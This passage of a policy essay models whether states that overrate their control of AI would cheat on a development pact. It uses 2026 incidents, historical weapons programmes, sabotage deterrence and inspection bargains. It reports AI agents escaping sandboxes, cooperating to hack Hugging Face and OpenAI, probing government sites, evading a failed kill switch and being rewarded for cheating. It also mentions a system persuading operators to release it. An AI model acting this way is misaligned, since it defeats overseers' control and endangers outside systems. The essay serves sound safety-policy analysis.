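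The New Indian Express applies the same model to Amodei's plan, in which the United States would slow down and keep advanced chips from China. It places the plan in Subversion, the world in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The newspaper reads the model as implying that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, which cutting its chip supply does not achieve. If so, a developer who sincerely wanted China to be careful would put more effort into sharing evidence of danger with Beijing.

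What developers and governments give up is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. The American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government that believed nothing else would matter once China took the lead would probably not allow China to buy the chips.

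Insincere statements can still weaken the deterrent, because a president may act on them, as the shuttle estimates suggested, and a boast can mislead a rival. Ferguson writes that roughly half of Trump's public utterances are bluffs. Suppose a Chinese official took this literally and saw a 50% chance that Trump meant it when he dismissed the danger. If the United States would cheat when he meant it and comply when he did not, the official would be 50% sure of American compliance. In the earlier examples, that is enough for an official who puts both countries' risk at 30% and needs to be only 26% sure to comply. It is slightly too low for an official who has found China's safeguards to be good, puts the risk there at 20%, and needs to be 55% sure.

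## Whether accidents change what states believe and do

Officials who overrate their control might become less confident after an accident at home. The risk of losing control would then deter them more as they gained experience, provided the early accidents were survivable. In 2026 several developers briefly lost control of AI systems and changed how they worked. The American and Chinese governments talked more about the danger, but neither agreed to slow down.

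### The accidents of 2026

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. It had put them in what it called "a highly isolated environment", according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). It had checked that the environment was secure, but it left out the protections it gives customers and the monitoring it ran on much of its other research. The agents still got out, and although they were supposed to work separately, they cooperated to break into Hugging Face's servers and later into part of OpenAI's own network.

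Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the alert to the attack the next day (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)). On 21 July it admitted its part and said the models involved included an unreleased one (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

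OpenAI could have found out earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what that meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). As at NASA, some employees had information that decision-makers lacked or did not understand.

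Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic presumably assumed those tests could not reach outsiders. It disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so for about three months it had either not noticed the first one or not announced it. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

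Also in September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal government websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). The agents seem to have obtained only information that was already public. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said separately that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department said it had found no evidence of any impact. OpenAI had to warn the agencies involved, so they had probably not understood what was happening on their own sites.

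On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training reached an outside chatbot after a configuration error gave it limited internet access. This time, a second model that OpenAI had assigned to watch it caught the escape, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. But the company's kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

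Chinese systems have had accidents too. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got past the barriers around a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in August. The Korea Times' opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) describes a similar escape found by an American firm, Frontier Security. In both accounts, foreign testers rather than the developer noticed the escape.

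Outsiders played a large part in exposing these accidents, and a covert racer would try to avoid such exposure. But if a secret project's AI agents broke into foreign companies, investigators could trace the break-ins to the project and reveal it. A state that expects to control its system will not count this among the risks of cheating.

### What the companies learned

After the July attack, OpenAI paused the training of models it planned to release and moved staff to security and safety work (TechSpot, *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*, August 2026). It also delayed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, though AFP reported that the release began on 3 September. Anthropic wrote in August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

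OpenAI paused again in late September. Condon links this pause to the disclosure about government websites a few hours earlier, while TechSpot reports that OpenAI linked it to the escape of 20 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, as Anthropic had recently done with its own (TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*). This gave up something valuable, because models learn useful skills by working online. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

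The most promising change is in what staff do when they are unsure. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. Under the new rules, they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. According to The Insider, OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop any of its models within 35 seconds and blocks them if the system itself fails.

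These measures show that the company raised its estimate of the danger. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and wrote that current models could already cause loss-of-control incidents. It blamed its training as well as its barriers, because it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. It also said that if its monitoring had been switched on, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

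A diagnosis like this can restore confidence as well as reduce it. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that customers get with ChatGPT. The test measured models that people could still stop, so it cannot justify the same reduction in the estimated risk of losing control of a superintelligence. An official who applied that reduction anyway would cut an estimate of 30% to 0.3%, far below the level at which cheating becomes worthwhile in the earlier model.

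The escape of 20 September came 25 days after OpenAI published its diagnosis, so the repairs had not fixed everything. The company seems to have accepted this. It told the press that it expected to "hit pause" again and acknowledged that models can find flaws even in the most secure test environments, according to TecnoAndroid. It still kept building. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from that model, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the July attack.

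Much of this might not carry over to a secret state project. OpenAI paused while journalists, customers and politicians were watching. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the July attack and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet for long. The leaders of a covert project would have a strong reason to hide an accident and could hide it from almost everyone.

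### What governments learned

The accidents were a more vivid version of a warning politicians had already heard. Before the July attack, Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that companies had been open about their models' deceptive behaviour in tests. The United States still had no national policy framework for AI safety, and he expected the deadlock to last for years (Goldstein, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*).

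Some politicians responded. Democratic congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory independent safety testing, and Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate. But a secret federal project would answer to the president, and Trump's position barely changed. On 14 September he called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The day after OpenAI announced its second pause, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot.

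In November Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). This was milder than his September claim that fear of AI was a hoax, but he did not link the change to the accidents in his speech.

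The president's main argument for going ahead is the lead over China, which concerns the stakes of the race. An escape is evidence about the risk of losing control, so he can believe every accident report without finding anything that rebuts his argument.

The administration did accept that the risks were worth discussing with Beijing. In September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions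 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The military agreement covers people handing decisions to AI, not AI systems going beyond what people had allowed, as happened in the accidents of 2026. Neither agreement limits what either country may build. Xi did raise the broader problem at the meeting, telling Trump that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

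Chinese state media presented the July attack as an American failure. A headline in the Chinese edition of Global Times called it an unprecedented loss-of-control accident in the United States (环球时报's *史无前例！美国出现人工智能失控事故，更多内幕曝光* (2026)). The article mostly summarised Reuters' reporting and said that the attack had raised new doubts about American companies' safety mechanisms. It added that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after American models refused to help it investigate. That part is true, and it makes the Chinese model look safe as well as useful, but it showed only that the model would analyse the evidence. Another state outlet, Science and Technology Daily, used the attack in a popular-science item to ask more generally whether AI might one day rebel (陈 (2026), in *科普一下*).

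Officials were less one-sided. On 1 September Wang Lihong of China's cyberspace regulator called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems. This closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done, but in The Standard's account she did not limit the warning to American models. She was looking for what the accident had in common with China's own situation, which is the opposite of distancing through differencing. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, worried instead that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, which is a fear of a rival's AI working as intended.

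It is hard to say how much the American accidents changed Chinese policy, because China's official warnings were already getting stronger. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* traces them to a safety framework of September 2024, which said that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, two months before the attack, regulators named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at stopping the agents. The September 2026 edition warned that AI was already showing signs of accelerating its own progress.

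These documents are evidence that Beijing does not ignore the danger. But according to The Standard, Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. An official who believes that may take loss of control seriously and still expect the state's own project to avoid it.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, drew a different lesson. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the kind of risk that worried Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel it too, though he also acknowledged the need for balance. An accident abroad can therefore encourage racing if it looks like a sign of the rival's lead. Kimi K3's escapes suggest that Xu underestimated how advanced Chinese models already were.

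Beijing also rejected calls to slow down. Asked about Amodei's September essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that threat narratives and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance (Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*). By late November neither government had announced that it would slow its own developers.

### How much one accident should change an estimate

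The governments' small response may be rational, because an accident with a weak system is only partial evidence about a superintelligence. How much it should change officials' estimates of the risk depends on what they believed before.

Suppose officials think their control methods are either sound, with a 5% risk of losing control of a superintelligence, or poor, with a 40% risk. They then have an accident with a weaker system, and accidents of that kind are four times as likely if the methods are poor. Bayes's rule gives the new estimates in the table. The last column assumes officials repair the fault and believe the repair has halved the risk. As before, a state that trusts its rival cheats if it puts the risk below 10%.

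| Initial confidence that the methods are sound | Risk before the accident | Risk after the accident | Risk after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 19% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| 90% | 8.5% | 15.8% | 7.9% |
| 99% | 5.4% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

The state in the middle row would have cheated before the accident. The accident corrects that decision, but only until the state trusts the repair, after which it would cheat again. The state that was 99% confident would cheat throughout. Even if it gave its repairs no credit, it would put the risk at only 9.9% after a second accident and would need a third to cross the threshold.

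An accident therefore does least to change the minds of the states most likely to cheat. This can happen even if they weigh the evidence fairly. All three states in the table update in the same way, but the most confident one starts further from the threshold. A state that avoids accidents by luck grows more confident with each quiet year, even if its methods are poor.

Repairs reduce risk, so a state that fixes a fault is right to lower its estimate somewhat. But it is hard to know whether that fault is the kind that would matter with a superintelligence. Repairing a test environment, for example, may not stop a system from persuading its operators to let it out. If officials believe the repair halved the total risk when it removed only a tenth, the state in the middle row acts as if its risk were 8%, although its own evidence implies 14%.

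Accidents that end mildly can also reassure people. Nobody is known to have died in the accidents of 2026, and the developers regained control each time. Officials could see these cases as failures of control or as proof that such failures are manageable. Rendall and colleagues expect apparent success in aligning AI to breed similar complacency. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which they consider almost certain to fail in the long run, but which states treat as if it will work forever because it has worked so far.

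### Earlier dangerous programmes

The scientists designing the atomic bomb were themselves worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised this at a Berkeley meeting in the summer of 1942, and Hans Bethe soon calculated that it could not happen. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument more fully in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They found that the explosion would lose energy faster than it could spread, but recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

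The limit Compton described, three chances in a million, shows how strongly a risk can deter people who think everything is at stake. In the model, a threshold that low means treating the catastrophe as roughly 330,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. Compton's rule would have stopped the test if the calculations had given a chance of one in 100,000. Bethe later insisted that there had never been any real chance, and Compton was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, so the actual discussion may have been less precise than his figure suggests.

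No outside body checked the work, as far as is known, and the physicists had a strong motive to find that the test was safe. But their theory was well understood and the margin was large. In 1954 American designers working from an incomplete theory expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because of a reaction in the fuel that they had overlooked. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States continued the test series that spring.

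The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer match for covert racing, because it broke an agreement. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and scientists later showed that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

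The accident did not end the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in it who later defected to the United States, wrote that the state moved anthrax production to a new and larger plant in Kazakhstan, which he helped to build. The state seems to have concluded that it had put a dangerous plant in the wrong place. Alibek also wrote that Soviet officials assumed the Americans had a secret programme of their own. He was a defector with a memoir to sell, but others have confirmed its main outline.

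Sverdlovsk shows that a state can see its own safeguards fail, know exactly why, and continue to cheat. It is weaker evidence about the loss-of-control deterrent than it seems, because the people who died lived near the laboratory and the leaders who decided to continue were in Moscow. An anthrax leak could kill a town but not threaten the Soviet state. In the model's terms, the leaders may have had an accurate p and a small D, in which case overconfidence played no part in their decision.

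The United States responded differently to a set of laboratory accidents in 2014. Government scientists had possibly exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, sent out a sample contaminated with a dangerous strain of bird flu, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make viruses more harmful or easier to spread, if it involved influenza or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The accidents had not involved gain-of-function experiments, so officials were drawing lessons from accidents in other kinds of work.

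The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review process for such studies. The pause had required fairly little sacrifice, since no rival was about to win anything by doing the experiments first, privately funded work could continue, and officials exempted some of the projects they had stopped. When Trump restricted this research again in May 2025, he ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous work in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until they had a new policy. There may have been good reasons for the difference, since American inspectors have less access to Chinese laboratories, but the order looks a little like an example of premise 3.

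### Whether the errors were large enough to matter

Premise 4 is that a state's mistake about its own risk is large enough to change its decision. A historical case would confirm this only if the state's evidence pointed to a serious chance of its own destruction, its leaders believed the chance was much smaller, and they went ahead for that reason. None of these programmes meets all three conditions. The Manhattan Project's scientists thought the risk of destroying everything was negligible, and they were right. Soviet leaders ran a risk that their state could easily survive. American officials in 2014 gave up very little by pausing.

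The AI companies come closest, because they keep building products that some of their leaders publicly say might threaten humanity. But each has rivals that are also building, and no agreement is in force. In the model, a developer in that position may do best to race even if its estimate is accurate. The companies' behaviour is therefore not evidence of whether they would cheat on a pact that everyone else was keeping.

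The historical record leaves out cases in which the deterrent worked, just as it leaves out wars that leaders decided not to fight. A government that considered a dangerous project and dropped it out of fear might leave only a few pages in a secret archive, where historians would not notice them, whereas a programme that went ahead leaves factories, victims and memoirs.

Fear of an accident may have affected Nazi Germany's atomic bomb project, but the evidence is thin. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that in 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer on whether scientists could keep a nuclear chain reaction under control with certainty. He recalled that Hitler was not pleased by the idea that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. Speer had many reasons to improve his own story, and he also gave a more ordinary explanation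 for abandoning the bomb that autumn: the scientists needed at least three or four years. If the fear had any effect, the project already looked unlikely to produce a bomb in time.

A state that gave up a secret superintelligence project would have even less reason to leave a record, because to take credit for its caution it would have to admit that it had thought about cheating.

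## How to restrain a state that trusts its own control

Some states may always overrate their own engineers, so an agreement needs other ways to restrain them. In the earlier model, a state that trusts its rival cheats if it expects to gain from a secret project. Other governments can increase the penalties for cheating, try to correct the state's estimate of the danger, or reduce what it would gain from cheating.

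### Detection and penalties

Let d be the chance that inspectors or spies find the project and stop it in time, and let F be the cost of the punishment that follows. As before, U is what the cheater expects to gain if nobody interferes. Cheating on a rival that complies pays when

(1 − d)U > dF.

The optimist in the earlier examples estimates its own risk of losing control at 7.5%, so it expects a U of 0.25, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Suppose it thinks it has a 50% chance of being discovered. If the penalty is 0.2, its expected gain of 0.125 exceeds its expected punishment of 0.1, so it cheats. Raising the penalty to 0.5 increases the expected punishment to 0.25, and the optimist complies.

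A state with no fear of losing control would have a U of 1, so at the same odds of discovery only a penalty above 1 would deter it. The optimist's fear is too weak to stop it from racing but cuts its gain by three quarters, so the penalty has to outweigh only the remaining quarter. The table shows the penalty needed at different odds of discovery, with W at 1 and D at 9.

| Own risk, as the state sees it | U | Penalty needed if d = 25% | If d = 50% | If d = 75% |
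|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 7.5% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 10% or more | 0 or less | None | None | None |

An agreement can therefore still work when overconfidence defeats the loss-of-control deterrent. Partly correcting the overconfidence also helps, because persuading a state to raise its estimate of the risk from 5% to 7.5% would halve the penalty needed to deter cheating, though it would not stop the cheating by itself.

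The penalty could be sanctions, a loss of chip supplies or the end of the agreement. The optimist would fear the end of the agreement, because it puts its rival's risk of losing control at 30% and expects to lose 1.575 in an open race. Its belief that its rival's AI is dangerous would therefore help to deter it from racing covertly. If discovery led to an open race, a 14% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it.

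Detection also reduces the trust a suspicious state needs before it will hold back. Suppose d and F are both 0.5, and the penalty applies even if the rival is cheating too. The optimist, which no level of trust could restrain before, now holds back if it is at least 84% sure that its rival is complying. For a state that puts its own risk at 12%, the trust needed falls from 89% to 61%.

But a state acts on its own estimate of d, as it does with the risk, and officials who overrate their engineers may also overrate their ability to keep a secret. If the optimist thinks discovery is only 20% likely, a penalty of 0.5 no longer deters it. Experience can correct this mistake more safely than it can correct overconfidence about controlling AI, because a state can survive the discovery of a small violation and learn from it.

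Experts disagree about how easily a state could hide an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it is harder to observe projects reliably than they suggest. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that developers might spread training across many sites, and that outsiders who can see a project may still misjudge what its AI can do.

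Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so inspectors would have to look so closely that they would expose industrial and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether a facility complies, though they call this idea speculative.

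### Threatening to sabotage the project

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that does not depend on the racer fearing loss of control of its own AI. States that suspected a rival of seeking dominance would start with spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, and might escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to missile strikes. Rivals would agree in advance what each step meant, and would keep large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

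Deterrence under MAIM depends on how risky a state's project looks to its rivals, not to the state itself. If premise 3 is right and states rate their rivals' projects as riskier than their own, they will be more willing to sabotage them, which makes the threat more believable. The selection effect that makes the most confident state the most likely to cheat also works in reverse here, because the most frightened rival is the most likely to sabotage. In the earlier example of five states with independent errors and an actual risk of 30%, the most frightened of any racer's four rivals would typically put the risk at about 93%.

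In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr restates several objections that he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. A state that reached superintelligence first could also prevent the attack.

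They also argued that sabotage leaves a state about as badly off as stopping voluntarily, since it loses the programme either way. That makes F zero in the formula, so any state with a positive U can expect to gain by cheating unless discovery is certain. At 90% odds of discovery the optimist still expects to gain 0.025, although the model ignores the cost of the project, which might cancel out so small a gain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage does leave a racer worse off than stopping would. A racer would have to divert money from research to protect its data centres, and protecting them would reveal its intentions, which could justify harsher measures.

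Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker in almost every respect. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to provoke a response. Rivals could rebuild a destroyed data centre or train their models elsewhere. A would-be saboteur might also fear retaliation, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

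Hendrycks and Khoja say this comparison misses the point because MAIM means disabling a project before it succeeds and does not require anyone to survive an attack and strike back. They would also draw the line at AI systems doing research with no human involvement. David Abecassis objects that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months or years. The timing matters because even an accurate inspector needs time to act.

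Delaney, Wildeford's co-author, later estimated probabilities in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. Even then, he writes, the standoff would last only if each side could verify that the other was not attempting a secret breakout.

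The greatest danger of MAIM is an attack on a harmless project. Suppose a state suspects that a rival's data centre is hiding a superintelligence project. It is sure that an attack would stop the project, and expects a loss of 1 from retaliation, equal to the value of victory. With L at 1 and D at 9, its expected loss from leaving a real project alone would be 1.8 if the rival had a 10% risk of losing control, and 3.4 if the risk were 30%. The state would therefore attack if it were more than 56% sure of its suspicion at a 10% risk, but would need to be only 29% sure at 30%. Exaggerating the rival's risk in this way roughly halves how sure the state must be before attacking. If it thought an attack had only an even chance of working, it would need to be 59% sure at a 30% risk, and would never attack at 10%.

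In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller stresses that such decisions depend on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. One possible reason he mentions for Chinese leaders not to attack is that they might doubt Washington could control AI built by a private American laboratory. That doubt would favor restraint if they expected the system to be useless to Washington, but it would be a reason to attack if they expected the system to escape and threaten China.

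The RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that an attack is relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than when it wants to prevent a rival's. A state confident of its own control would fit the first case, so restraining it before it gains a monopoly may also prevent a later war.

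### Correcting the estimate

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from the RAND paper that if the danger of an attack depends on leaders' belief in powerful AI, explaining its importance to them could make war more likely. Warnings about loss of control have the same problem. A general warning raises a state's estimate of the risk that it will lose control of its own AI, which discourages cheating, but also its estimate of the risk that its rival will, which encourages sabotage. Evidence about weaknesses in the state's own project is safer because it mainly discourages cheating.

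Tests that both governments accept could provide such evidence, if they agree beforehand what would count as a failure. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under different instructions. Results therefore depend heavily on how a test is designed, and a government that chose its test afterwards could easily find a reassuring one. Outside testers discovered the escapes of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so tests can reveal faults that a developer has missed or not reported. But they may not change a leader's mind, since Trump's position barely moved after real escapes.

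If states shared incident reports, a lucky year would be less likely to mislead them. Suppose poor control methods carry a 40% chance of a serious accident each year. A state that uses them has a 60% chance of a quiet year, after which it will wrongly feel safer. If five states use equally poor methods and report every accident, the chance that none has an accident that year is only 8%. Officials would still have to accept that another country's accident was relevant to them. And a state that reported honestly while its rival hid its accidents could invite sabotage.

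Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Feynman's shuttle figures give some reason to expect outsiders to help, since the consultant with the least to gain gave the highest estimate of engine failure. But the pledges bind only companies, and a government could move a secret project to a site that no evaluator visits. Evaluators who worked in a laboratory every day might still notice if its best researchers disappeared, so they could also make detection more likely.

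Friedman argues that brief training can reduce officials' overconfidence. His survey suggests that an official who corrected for the errors it revealed would raise an 8% estimate of the risk to roughly 30% and lower a 90% estimate to 57%. If officials comply only when they put the risk above 10%, an official who had estimated 8% would switch from cheating to complying, and nobody who already complied would start to cheat. However, about half the statements in a typical quiz are true, so the same correction could badly overstate a rare danger.

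Officials can also start with the record of similar projects before considering what is special about their own. Feynman reported that the range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that exceptional care might achieve one in 100. The shuttle used two such boosters per flight and lost one vehicle to a booster in 135 flights, or one failure in 270 boosters. Feynman's lowest estimate was almost three times that rate, but NASA's managers had understated the risk to the whole shuttle more than a thousandfold.

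No comparable record exists for superintelligence. The nearest substitute would be a count of attempts to confine weaker systems, including the successful ones, since a list of escapes alone cannot give a failure rate. This count would probably understate the risk, because a superintelligence would be better at escaping, but it would still be a more sober starting point than the opinions of the team seeking funding.

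### Reducing the prize

A smaller prize restrains a state even if it never changes its mind about the danger. With D at 9, the optimist, which puts its own risk at 7.5%, would comply alongside a rival it trusted if the prize, W, fell from 1 to below 0.73. For a state that put its own risk at 2%, W would have to fall below 0.18, so shrinking the prize works best on moderate optimists.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which the loser of a safe race still receives part of the benefits. For two equal states, cutting the winner's advantage by 30% means that a state would pause against a racing rival once a catastrophe's harm reached about 5.9 times the value of a safe win, down from about 8.9 times. Their formulas also imply that if the advantage fell below about 39% of its maximum, each state would pause if its rival did, even if a catastrophe were no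 worse than getting nothing. If a state thought racing carried a 5% risk when the true figure was 15%, cutting the advantage to a third would restore the threshold it would have had with a correct estimate.

Roussel and colleagues treat the winner's advantage as depending on how hostile the states are to each other, how much the loser also benefits, and how quickly winning turns into military power. James Fearon, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the military advantage is large. He expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting states that manage their arsenals well, so that a lead in AI would not let one great power conquer another. If he is right, some states overrate the advantage of winning as well as their control of their AI.

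States can also make themselves harder to dominate. Mazarr recommends protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing to recover from disruption, alongside promises between states not to attack each other's AI industries. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. RAND argued in July 2026 that countries which lose the sprint to advanced AI could later pull ahead if they were better at managing its risks. The more resilient each state is, the less its rival gains by winning the race. But some of these measures, such as hiding and dispersing data centres, would make inspections harder, so a state would have to choose which remedy to rely on.

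Promises to share the gains are harder to believe. Delaney doubts that any promise the United States made beforehand would bind it once it was dominant, because the usual international pressure would no longer work. He suggests instructing the AI system itself never to help overthrow a foreign government, but expects Washington to be reluctant. An uncontrolled system might also ignore the instruction.

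It might be easier to change what officials believe they would gain by winning the race. Mueller advises leading countries not to oversell the military potential of advanced AI, but concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it and that their claims get more attention than those of governments.

### Trading inspections

Believing that a rival's AI is more dangerous than its own has the useful effect of making a state keener to inspect the rival. Suppose a state that is keeping an agreement is 80% sure its rival is too, and inspections would have a 50% chance of finding and stopping any secret project. With L at 1 and D at 9, those inspections are worth 0.16 to the state if it puts the rival's risk of losing control at 7.5%, and 0.34 if it puts that risk at 30%.

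The rival will presumably want to inspect in return, so the state must decide whether seeing the rival's laboratories is worth opening its own. By accepting perfect inspections on both sides, the optimist, which plans to cheat, would give up an expected gain of 0.25 if the rival would have complied anyway, and avoid an expected loss of 1.575 if the rival would have raced. It should therefore accept unless it is more than 86% sure that the rival would comply without inspections. If it thought the rival's project was as safe as its own, it would refuse whenever it was more than 73% sure. Believing that the rival's project is less safe than its own therefore makes even a state that plans to cheat more willing to admit inspectors.

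Inspections make the bargain less attractive because they might expose secrets. If that exposure lowers the optimist's payoff by 0.1, the optimist refuses the bargain above 81% with the asymmetry and above 62% without it. Vaynman and Volpe's own proposal avoids some of this loss. Leading states and companies would form a cartel and adopt markers, such as distinct hardware, that separate military AI from civilian AI. That would help with weapons, but a superintelligence could escape from a civilian laboratory just as easily as from a military one.

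Foreign inspectors might also correct the state's opinion of its own safeguards. They would have strong reason to look for faults and would not risk their careers by reporting them, and their findings could reach the leader without passing through the project's managers. The leader would suspect them of exaggerating, so they would need to demonstrate the fault and let the state's own engineers reproduce it.

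The bargain fails with a state that trusts both its own engineers and its rival's word, because such a state expects to gain by cheating and sees little need to inspect its rival. The rival could still refuse to sign without inspections, which would leave the state no promise of restraint to exploit.
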